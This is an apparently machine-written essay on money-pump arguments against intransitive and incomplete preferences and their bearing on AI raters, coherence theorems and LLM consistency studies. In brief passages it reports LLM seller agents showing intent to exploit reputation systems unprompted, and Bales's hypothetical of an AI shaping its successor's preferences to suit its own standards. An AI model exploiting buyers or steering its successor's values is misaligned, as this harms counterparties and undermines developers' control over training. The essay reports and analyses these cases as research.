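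### Ties stop the standard pump

Suppose an agent shares the preferences of the rater who notices only quality differences above 1.5, and holds the best of three answers with qualities 2, 1 and 0. A dealer could profit if the agent swapped the best answer for the middle one, then the middle one for the worst, and then paid to get the best one back. The agent would pay for the last swap, but its preferences don't require it to accept the first two, since it is indifferent between the answers in each pair. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference, not other kinds of intransitivity.

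One fix is to add small payments to the swaps. If the agent is indifferent between two answers, adding a cent to one should make the agent prefer it. Gustafsson shows that, given this assumption, small payments can turn any pattern of intransitive indifference into a cycle of strict preferences. But he worries that the assumption takes for granted part of what the argument is meant to prove. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip has a $1 charge, even though she prefers Boston without the charge. Similarly, a rater who prefers one answer only when the difference exceeds a threshold may remain indifferent between two answers after a typo in one is corrected.

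### The 2010 pump

In 2010, Gustafsson published a pump for preferences that are intransitive but contain no cycle. Instead of breaking ties with payments, the dealer sells tickets that pay out according to where a coloured wheel stops:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer |
| 2 | Middle answer | Worst answer | Best answer |
| 3 | Worst answer | Best answer | Middle answer |

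If the wheel stops on red or blue, the agent is indifferent between what tickets 1 and 2 give. If it stops on green, ticket 2 gives the best answer and ticket 1 the worst. The agent therefore seems to have good reason to prefer ticket 2 to ticket 1. By the same reasoning, it prefers ticket 3 to ticket 2 (because of blue) and ticket 1 to ticket 3 (because of red). These preferences form a strict cycle, so the dealer can run the ordinary pump on the tickets.

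The argument adds the dominance principle that an agent should prefer one ticket to another if it is at least as good on every colour and better on some colour that might come up. Mongin notes that everyone accepts a weaker principle, which applies only when a ticket is better on every colour. The weaker principle doesn't apply here because each pair of tickets ties on two of the three colours.

Mongin does not reject the stronger principle, but he thinks the pump works less widely than it appears to. The agent has to believe that each colour might come up, and the dealer cannot make it believe this. If it is certain that the wheel will never stop on red, it no longer prefers ticket 1 to ticket 3, and the cycle disappears. (Its preferences are still not transitive, since it prefers 3 to 2 and 2 to 1 but is indifferent between 3 and 1.)

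His deeper objection is that preferences may depend on the events themselves. He imagines a climber choosing between three mountains for next year who doesn't know how fit he will be. If he is in excellent shape, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is in mediocre shape, he will find them equally horrendous. He will prefer the highest to the lowest only if his fitness is fair, and even then he will be indifferent between either of them and the middle one. Tickets that pay out according to his fitness therefore give him only one of the three strict preferences needed for a cycle.

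A dealer could use a coloured wheel instead. Mongin says this doesn't help, because each colour still leaves the climber's fitness open. But the dealer can consider all nine combinations of colour and fitness. In the six where the climber's fitness is excellent or mediocre, he is indifferent between any two tickets, and in the other three he has the same preferences as the agent in the table. If he thinks all nine are possible, the dominance principle seems to produce the cycle again. Mongin's objection is stronger when the agent cares about the colours themselves, as a superstitious gambler might.

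If the three colours are equally likely, each ticket gives a one-in-three chance of each answer. An agent that cares only about its chances then has no reason to prefer any ticket to another, yet the dominance principle requires it to prefer each ticket to one of the others. Gustafsson could blame the intransitive preferences, because transitive ones never lead to this conflict. But an agent with a threshold could just as well keep its preferences and compare tickets by their odds, and it would then have no reason to pay the dealer for a different ticket.

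Gustafsson has a separate pump for an agent that, like some AI judges, prefers A to B and B to C but ties A with C. The agent holds A, and accepting any of these offers ends the dealings:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for a slightly improved C.
4. Swap A for C.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. At the third, it takes the improved C, which is better than C and no worse than A. This step assumes the agent is cautious and takes the sure option if waiting could turn out worse but not better. It prefers B to the improved C, and prefers A minus $1 to B, so it pays $1 at the start. An agent with a fixed threshold never has this pattern of preferences, because its strict preferences are transitive.

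### Losing a little at a time

An agent with a threshold can still lose without tickets or lotteries. Suppose it holds something of quality 20 and notices only differences above 1.5. A dealer offers ten swaps, each lowering the quality by 1. If the agent compares each offer only with what it now holds, it finds every swap acceptable and may end up with quality 10.

If the agent also refuses anything clearly worse than what it held earlier, it accepts the first swap, since 19 is not clearly worse than 20. It refuses the second swap because 18 is 2 below where it started, so its total loss is 1. With smaller steps it could lose a little more, but never more than the threshold of 1.5.

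A third agent swaps only when the new item is clearly better than what it holds. It loses nothing, but it pays for this safety when the offers improve:

| Rule for swapping | Ten swaps that each lower quality by 1 | Ten swaps that each raise quality by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the offer is clearly worse than what it holds | Loses 10 | Gains 10 |
| Also refuse anything clearly worse than what it held earlier | Loses 1 | Gains 10 |
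| Accept only if the offer is clearly better than what it holds | Loses 0 | Gains 0 |

None of the losses in the table is forced. The first agent is indifferent to every downward swap and would lose 5 on average if it flipped a coin each time. The dealer can make the offers more tempting by adding a small payment to each, as with the self-torturer. Once the agent has fallen to quality 10, the dealer can also charge it to return to 20, which it clearly prefers.

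A fixed threshold also undermines Gustafsson's assumption that an agent who prefers one item to another would still prefer it at some price that the agent minds paying. With a threshold of 1.5 and items of quality 2 and 0, no such price exists. The agent would notice the price only if it exceeded 1.5, but would still prefer the better item only if the price was below 0.5. This agent's losses therefore typically build up through steps that are each too small for it to notice.

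### When the agent has not ranked the options

Suppose a traveller has a preferential gap between the trips to Austin and Boston, and adding a dollar to either trip does not make the traveller prefer it. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) warn in *Small amendment arguments* that this test reveals incompleteness only under certain conditions on rational preference. Complete preferences with intransitive indifference could produce the same answers. Van Hees et al. suggest that this case would be more troubling, since the test arguably shows a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete.

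The simplest money pump for a gap makes the original item slightly worse, which Gustafsson calls souring it. Suppose the traveller holds the Austin trip. A dealer offers to swap it for Boston, and then to swap Boston for Austin with a $1 charge. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she pays $1 for a trip she already had. She may also refuse either swap, so the dealer cannot count on a profit.

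A sweetening pump reverses the last offer. The traveller can swap Austin for Boston, and then Boston for Austin with a $1 bonus. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps the Austin trip and loses nothing, but she misses a sure gain of $1.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has proposed the third rule in the table above, under which agents with gaps in their preferences trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they hold. This rule blocks the souring pump because the traveller never gives up Austin for Boston. For the same reason, she misses the dollar in the sweetening case.

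The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule that uses memory instead: never choose an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. The traveller may swap Austin for Boston, but having turned down the free Austin trip, she won't then take it with a $1 charge. She may also take Austin with the bonus. (The rule doesn't make her take it, though. Since it looks only at the past, she could still keep the plain Austin trip. To be sure of avoiding this, she also has to look ahead and discard any plan that ends in something strictly worse than another plan would give her.)

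Thornley argues that his rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Such an agent gives up an option only if it can later reach something that is not strictly worse. Suppose the agent gave up A, and the rule later forbade it to take X because X is worse than A, which left it with something worse than X. By transitivity, that would also be worse than A. Everything within reach would then be worse than A, so the agent would not have made the choices that led there.

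The proof does not cover strict cycles. Suppose the candidate in the dean's office has given up A and now holds B. The rule forbids her to take A minus $20, even though she strictly prefers it to B, so she can obey the rule only by choosing against her preferences.

### Gustafsson's pump for gaps

Gustafsson thinks he can force the traveller to pay. She holds the Austin trip, and accepting any offer ends the dealings:

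1. Keep Austin and pay $1.
2. Keep Austin and pay $2.
3. Swap Austin for Boston.
4. Swap Austin for Boston and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, she might either pay $1 for Boston or keep Austin, since she hasn't ranked these outcomes. At the third offer, she can take Boston for free. If she waits, she might end up paying $1 for Boston, and she can't get anything she prefers to free Boston, so by the rule of caution she takes it. At the second offer, she might choose either Austin less $2 or Boston, since she hasn't ranked these either. At the first offer, then, if she waits, she might end up with Austin less $2, and she can't get anything she prefers to Austin less $1. So she pays $1, although she could have kept Austin for free by refusing every offer.

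Thornley's rule changes her predictions. If she has turned down Austin less $1, she won't later accept Austin less $2. If she has turned down free Boston, she won't later pay $1 for it. Waiting can therefore lead only to free Austin or free Boston. Neither is worse than Austin less $1, so caution no longer gives her a reason to pay.

Gustafsson objects to letting the past matter in this way. When the traveller considers Austin with a charge, the free Austin trip is no longer available, and he regards its loss as a sunk cost. If she pays the charge, he says, she should regret her earlier choice to give up the free trip, not the payment. Thornley's rule rejects separability, as a resolute plan does. But the traveller's use of memory is much easier to defend, because she only chooses between options she hasn't ranked, while a resolute agent with a strict cycle has to override a preference to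 keep to its plan.

Gustafsson also says that a variation of this pump works against indifference that survives a small loss. This is plausible for someone who notices every dollar between two Austin trips but not between Austin and Boston, but it fails for an agent with a single fixed threshold. Such an agent takes free Boston at the third offer out of caution only if it finds free Boston, but not Austin, clearly better than Boston less $1, so Boston must score higher than Austin. By the same reasoning, the first offer requires Austin less $1 to score higher than Boston. These can't both be true, so this pump can't force the agent to pay.

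### The dispute over coherence theorems

This dispute matters in AI safety because some researchers have used "coherence theorems" to argue that advanced systems will end up maximising expected utility. They claim the theorems show that any agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility will follow strategies worse than others available to it, and that advanced systems would avoid such strategies.

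Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem establishes which preferences a utility function can represent, but it isn't about losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which concern sure losses from bets, restrict an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments come closest, but they depend on debatable assumptions such as separability. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity also assume completeness, so they lose their force if an agent may have gaps in its preferences. His money pump against strict cycles, however, doesn't depend on completeness.

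Thornley's critics answer that only an agent's behaviour matters, and that a traveller who follows his rule behaves like someone with complete preferences who values the options in her first choice equally. This is true of any single series of trades. But if she started with Boston and had never turned down Austin, she might swap Boston for Austin with a $1 charge. She refuses that swap if she has already given up the free Austin trip. No fixed ranking of the trips explains both choices unless it also depends on how she came to hold Boston.

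Another criticism concerns an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Given a choice between A and C, it might take C. But if choosing C also gave it the chance to switch to B, it would foresee switching and pay a cent to get A instead. It would be paying to avoid an extra option. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never ends up with something strictly worse than another option it could have had. The agent behaves oddly, but it isn't traded into a sure loss.

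### Incomplete or merely indeterminate?

A vague preference can look the same as a missing one. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2016) discusses someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law, who doesn't want to judge either at least as preferred as the other. Her preferences may be incomplete, meaning that she has no ranking of the two careers. Or they may be complete but indeterminate, meaning that she prefers law, prefers music or ranks them equally, but it is unsettled which. Gustafsson argues that the money pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate.

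One explanation comes from supervaluationism, which considers every acceptable way to make a vague term precise. Suppose an agent holds A, prefers A to B and B to C, and has no clear preference between A and C. In the pump that puts the payment first, the dealer offers C last. If the missing preference is a gap, the dealer cannot rely on the agent to take C. The agent might keep A for free, so it has no reason to pay at the start.

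If the preference is indeterminate, there are three ways to settle it:

| How the agent ranks A and C | Resulting preferences | Which pump works |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | Transitive | None |
| C over A | Strict cycle | The pump that puts the payment first |
| A and C tied | Intransitive, with no strict cycle | The pump with the improved C |

Both ways of violating transitivity expose the agent to a money pump. To be safe however the matter is settled, it must prefer A to C, as transitivity requires. An agent with a preference gap between A and C can avoid both pumps without preferring A to C.

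Gustafsson later tries to close this escape route with a money pump for preferential gaps, which is meant to show that rationality requires completeness. He doesn't think completeness requires an opinion about every pair in advance. A calculator doesn't store every sum, but it has a procedure for working out any sum someone enters. A scalar reward model is complete in this sense, since it can score any two answers it receives.

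An indeterminate agent can also lose by settling the same question differently from one trade to the next. Rabinowicz describes someone undecided between two complete orderings. The traveller, for example, might be undecided between ranking Boston first, Austin second and Austin less $1 last, and ranking Austin first, Austin less $1 second and Boston last. If she follows the first ordering when she swaps Austin for Boston, and the second when she swaps Boston for Austin less $1, she ends up a dollar poorer, which both orderings rank below the trip she started with. She would have avoided this loss by following either ordering throughout.

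Rabinowicz thinks each swap might be rational even though making both is not. Gustafsson disagrees, because if each swap were rational, nothing would keep the agent from the loss when it makes either choice. Whoever is right, an agent with several orderings needs some way to use the same one in every trade. If it picks an ordering at random each time, as Chawla and colleagues suggest language models may do, it can make both swaps.

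Whether a rater can be traded into a sure loss depends on what is vague about "more helpful". If only the relative weight of clarity and completeness is unsettled, an agent that keeps to one weight is safe. If it is unsettled how large a gap in clarity overrides completeness, the agent may be open to a sure loss whichever threshold is correct.

A forced-choice form can record the same choice in all of these cases. If an agent traded by the preferences behind that choice, the risks would be:

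| What lies behind the choice | What a dealer could do | What would protect the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The rater overlooks small differences | Lower quality step by step, if the agent accepts swaps it is indifferent to | Comparing each offer with what it held earlier |
| A second criterion settles close calls and creates a strict cycle | Make the agent pay for what it already has, even if it foresees every offer | Keeping to a plan against its own preferences |
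| The rater has not ranked the answers | Return a slightly worse version of what the agent gave up, if it ignores the past | Never choosing anything worse than what it turned down |
| The weights are unsettled, but each acceptable weight gives a ranking | Profit only if the agent changes weights between trades | Keeping to one weight |
| The threshold is unsettled, but each acceptable one gives the same cycle | Make the agent pay, as with any strict cycle | Keeping to a plan against its own preferences |

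## Are AI systems trained this way likely to be exploited in practice?

An agent with a strict cycle of preferences loses money only if the cycle survives training and the agent is then offered trades that exploit it. Some AI researchers expect training to remove the cycle.

### The argument from training pressure

In a talk that Self-Aware Systems published in 2009 as *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives*, Steve Omohundro said that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. He meant that it can lose resources without getting anything that, by its own values, makes up for the loss. His simplest example was a circular preference.

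Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* that people should not expect to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimised agent, because one that humans can easily spot is also easy for the agent to remove. In his example, a passenger with cyclic preferences spends $150 on taxis between three cities and ends up where she started, a waste anyone can see without knowing a theorem about preferences. An agent that behaves like this may notice and change its behaviour, its programmers may fix it, or a training algorithm may reinforce whatever behaviour avoids the waste.

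This prediction is about behaviour, so it would also fit an agent that kept its cyclic preferences but learned to stick to a plan.

Yudkowsky also allows for two loopholes. Some kinds of training might produce a capable agent yet overlook a particular inconsistency, and a harmless inconsistency might not be worth the computing power needed to remove it. RLHF on single answers looks like the first loophole. If a chatbot chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate conversations, nobody adds up the losses, so its reward doesn't fall. Training on long tasks with a budget would penalize such cycles, because an agent that spent its budget cycling through the same options would fail more often.

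### Bales's reply

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales accepts that a dealer could exploit an agent with intransitive preferences, but doubts that training will remove all such preferences.

Bales starts with organisations that have survived strong competition. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce Condorcet's cycle, and a democracy's preferences can change with each government. Since boards and democracies persist, he infers that being exploitable does them little harm or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. The comparison is less reassuring for an AI agent that trades all day. A board rarely takes three related votes in a row and pays for each change of mind, so its routines may protect it from exploitation despite its cyclic preferences.

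Bales then argues that consistency brings smaller benefits than it seems to. To exploit an agent's cyclic preferences, a dealer must know them, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods involved. If one of the goods is a rare mineral, for example, the dealer needs a supply of it. A dealer who meets these conditions can usually also lie, make threats or use better knowledge of the market, and transitive preferences don't protect against any of these.

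Making an agent more consistent also takes effort that developers could put into improving its financial reasoning, which might save it more money. Making perfectly consistent choices among finely described options can take more computation than any real system has.

Another problem arises if an AI system helps to train its successor. Suppose the first system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but gives its successor a transitive ranking with A first and C last. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, even though the first system prefers C. The first system has to weigh this against what a successor with cyclic preferences would lose to dealers who exploit them. If choices between A and C are common and such dealers are rare, the first system does better by its own standards if it passes on its cyclic preferences.

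*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a way to test language models for intransitive preferences. The experimenter gives a model a problem that involves several resources, has it choose between every pair, and looks for cycles. The experimenter then asks the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove each cycle. Its answers might not match what it would do if it could train a successor.

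Bales makes a weaker claim than Yudkowsky, concluding that training will push systems towards choices that nobody can exploit, mostly in situations they are likely to meet, and most strongly where exploitation is a serious risk.

He says that someone must know the agent's preferences, but some losses don't require this. The taxi passenger loses $150 even if no driver knows where she likes to be. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky adds that going in circles can waste time that nobody else gains. An agent editing a report could waste paid computing time on its own by making the report clearer, then more complete, then shorter, and then clearer again. But developers would probably notice an agent that never finished its report. The cycles most likely to remain after training are those that rarely come up or waste too little to notice, which fits Bales's weaker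 claim.

### Does training make models more consistent?

The clearest evidence comes from forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it won't, and will take either side of a bet at those odds. A bettor can charge the model 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. This set of bets is called a Dutch book, and its guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

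*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews several studies of this kind. In one, Paleka and colleagues asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events and measured how much an adversary could be sure to improve on the models' forecasts. The inconsistencies were substantial even for models that reason at length before answering. In another, Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecast questions, and its inconsistencies decreased although the training did not target consistency.

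That second result supports the training-pressure argument, but it may not carry over to preferences. True probabilities are consistent with one another, so a model tends to become more consistent as it gets closer to them. When raters compare letters of condolence by a vague standard, there may be no true ranking for training to approach.

Studies of preferences are less encouraging. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues, who tested whether models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including transitivity. They found widespread violations, though fewer in models that reasoned more before answering. Andrews also reports that Chadwick and colleagues found intransitive preferences in language models that a money pump could directly exploit, but he gives no figures for how much the models would lose. No published study appears to have trained an agent on vague ratings and then run a money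 pump on it.

### Dividing a budget

Economists often test consistency by asking people to divide a budget between goods as prices change. If someone buys basket A when basket B is cheaper, and later buys B when A is cheaper, no stable ranking can explain her choices, provided she always wants more of each good. The usual score, the critical cost efficiency index, is 1 if some ranking explains every choice. A score of 0.95 means that a ranking explains them only if the experimenter ignores savings of up to 5% of the budget.

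Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 such decisions. In each one it divided 100 points between two goods, such as meat and tomatoes, or money now and money in a month. Its average score was above 0.997 in all four kinds of decision, higher than that of 347 people who did the same tasks. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for four families of models:

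| Chooser | Risky assets | Sharing money with another person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Humans (range of averages across experiments) | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

These scores are reassuring about simple purchases but provide little evidence about cycles among three options. Chen and colleagues note that with two goods, checking pairs of baskets is enough, because any longer cycle comes with a direct reversal between two baskets. Their design therefore can't detect an agent whose preferences are consistent for every pair of baskets but form a cycle among three.

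The high scores also depended on the format. GPT-3.5 became significantly less consistent when prices were written as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", and when it had to pick one of 11 ready-made baskets. Picking from a short list is closer to what raters do and what shopping agents do on web pages.

### Losses that transitive preferences would not prevent

AI agents can lose money in simulated markets even if their preferences are consistent. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested language models as sellers in a market where buyers could judge sellers only by reputation. It probed the sellers for signs that they intended to exploit weaknesses in the reputation system without being told to. Signs of intent to exploit one weakness, the early rounds before buyers' feedback catches up, appeared in 43% of cases (±14 points). This kind of exploitation could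 also harm a buyer whose preferences are transitive.

Having less information than the other party can be just as expensive. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated 600 one-shot markets in which an expert, played by a language model, knew more than the customer about what the customer needed. The researchers told the expert to be selfish, to dislike inequality or to value efficiency, or gave it no objective. In some markets, customers could expect to lose money under all four conditions.

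A seller who controls the menu can also exploit the sensitivity to menu position that Buchanan and Foster found. The seller could steer the agent towards whichever of two similar products earns more, or even lead it from one to the other and back by changing the order between offers.

### How much an inconsistency costs

A count of cycles treats a mistake over pennies like a mistake over a month's salary. The money pump index, which Echenique and colleagues introduced in 2011, measures the cost instead. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, illustrates it with a shopper who makes three trips and buys a different basket each time. The table shows what every basket would have cost on each trip, with the shopper's actual purchases in bold:

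| Prices on | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | **11** | 8 | 15 |
| Trip 2 | 7 | **9** | 8 |
| Trip 3 | 12 | 13 | **15** |

On the first trip she paid 11 for basket 1 although basket 2 cost only 8, so she seems to prefer basket 1. On the second trip she paid 9 for basket 2 although basket 1 cost only 7, so she seems to prefer basket 2. A dealer who knew this could sell her the basket she wants on each trip and buy the other one at the market price. He would make 3 on the first trip and 2 on the second, and his stock would be the same as before. The index for a cycle is his profit as a share of what she spent:

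index = (what she paid − what the same baskets cost with the order shifted) / what she paid

The index for the first two trips is (20 − 15) / 20 = 0.25. Trips 2 and 3 form another cycle, with an index of 3/24 = 0.125. All three trips also form a cycle, because she chose basket 1 over basket 2, basket 2 over basket 3, and basket 3 over basket 1. She paid 35 for baskets that would have cost 28 in the shifted order, so the index for this cycle is 0.2. The average of the three indices is about 0.19.

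Kader also applied the index to the grocery purchases of 494 households over 26 weeks and found that 396 made inconsistent choices, with an average index of about 0.06. A dealer could in theory have taken about 6% of what they spent on the purchases in a typical cycle, but only by standing between each household and the shop. This illustrates Bales's point that people can be exploitable even when no one is in a position to exploit them.

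His other condition, that a dealer must know the preferences, is easier to meet than it sounds. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, study a dealer who can't predict either the next prices or the next purchase. They prove that if she knows how often each price and each basket comes up overall, she can make as much per period in the long run as a dealer with perfect foresight. Ordinary sales records might be enough. (Their measure is stricter than the money pump index, so even a shopper whose choices fit a transitive ranking can have a positive total. It therefore shouldn't be read as the cost of cycles alone.)

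### Measuring an AI agent

Chen and colleagues computed the money pump index for GPT-3.5 as a check on their main score, so the index can be applied to language models. Applying it to preferences learned from vague ratings is harder because raters choose between answers that have no prices. An experimenter would have to add prices, for instance by giving the agent 100 credits to spend on making a report clearer, more complete and shorter, and changing the price of each improvement from round to round. With three improvements to buy, the agent's choices could form a cycle among three baskets without a direct reversal between any two.

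The agent would also need the same preferences in every round. A person who buys a banana at noon and a carrot at one o'clock may want different things at different times. Each round with a language model can be a new conversation, which removes much of this problem. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, and cites a study in which expert personas made its choices much less consistent.

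Even a careless agent will have a positive index by chance, so the experimenter would need to compare its score with those of simulated agents that spend their credits at random. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* did this for the efficiency index. Calculating the exact average over all cycles soon becomes impractical, since 25 choices allow more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten, so Kader's method estimates it from a random sample of cycles.

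The index assumes that the agent would keep making the same choices while a dealer profited from them. To test this, an experimenter would have to offer the agent the actual trades, tell it what it had already paid, and see whether it stopped. An agent with a high index might still refuse to pay twice for the same basket, which is the behaviour Yudkowsky expects training to produce.

If the agent kept paying, its developers could train it to be more consistent. Andrews proposes generating choice problems automatically and penalising inconsistent answers, which requires no human ratings. He has doubts about using the money pump index as the penalty because it can jump when a choice changes slightly, whereas the efficiency index changes smoothly. Such training would make consistency easier to achieve than Bales suggests, at least for purchases that resemble the training problems. But an agent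 can consistently pursue the wrong thing, so the training would not bring its preferences closer to what raters meant by "more helpful".
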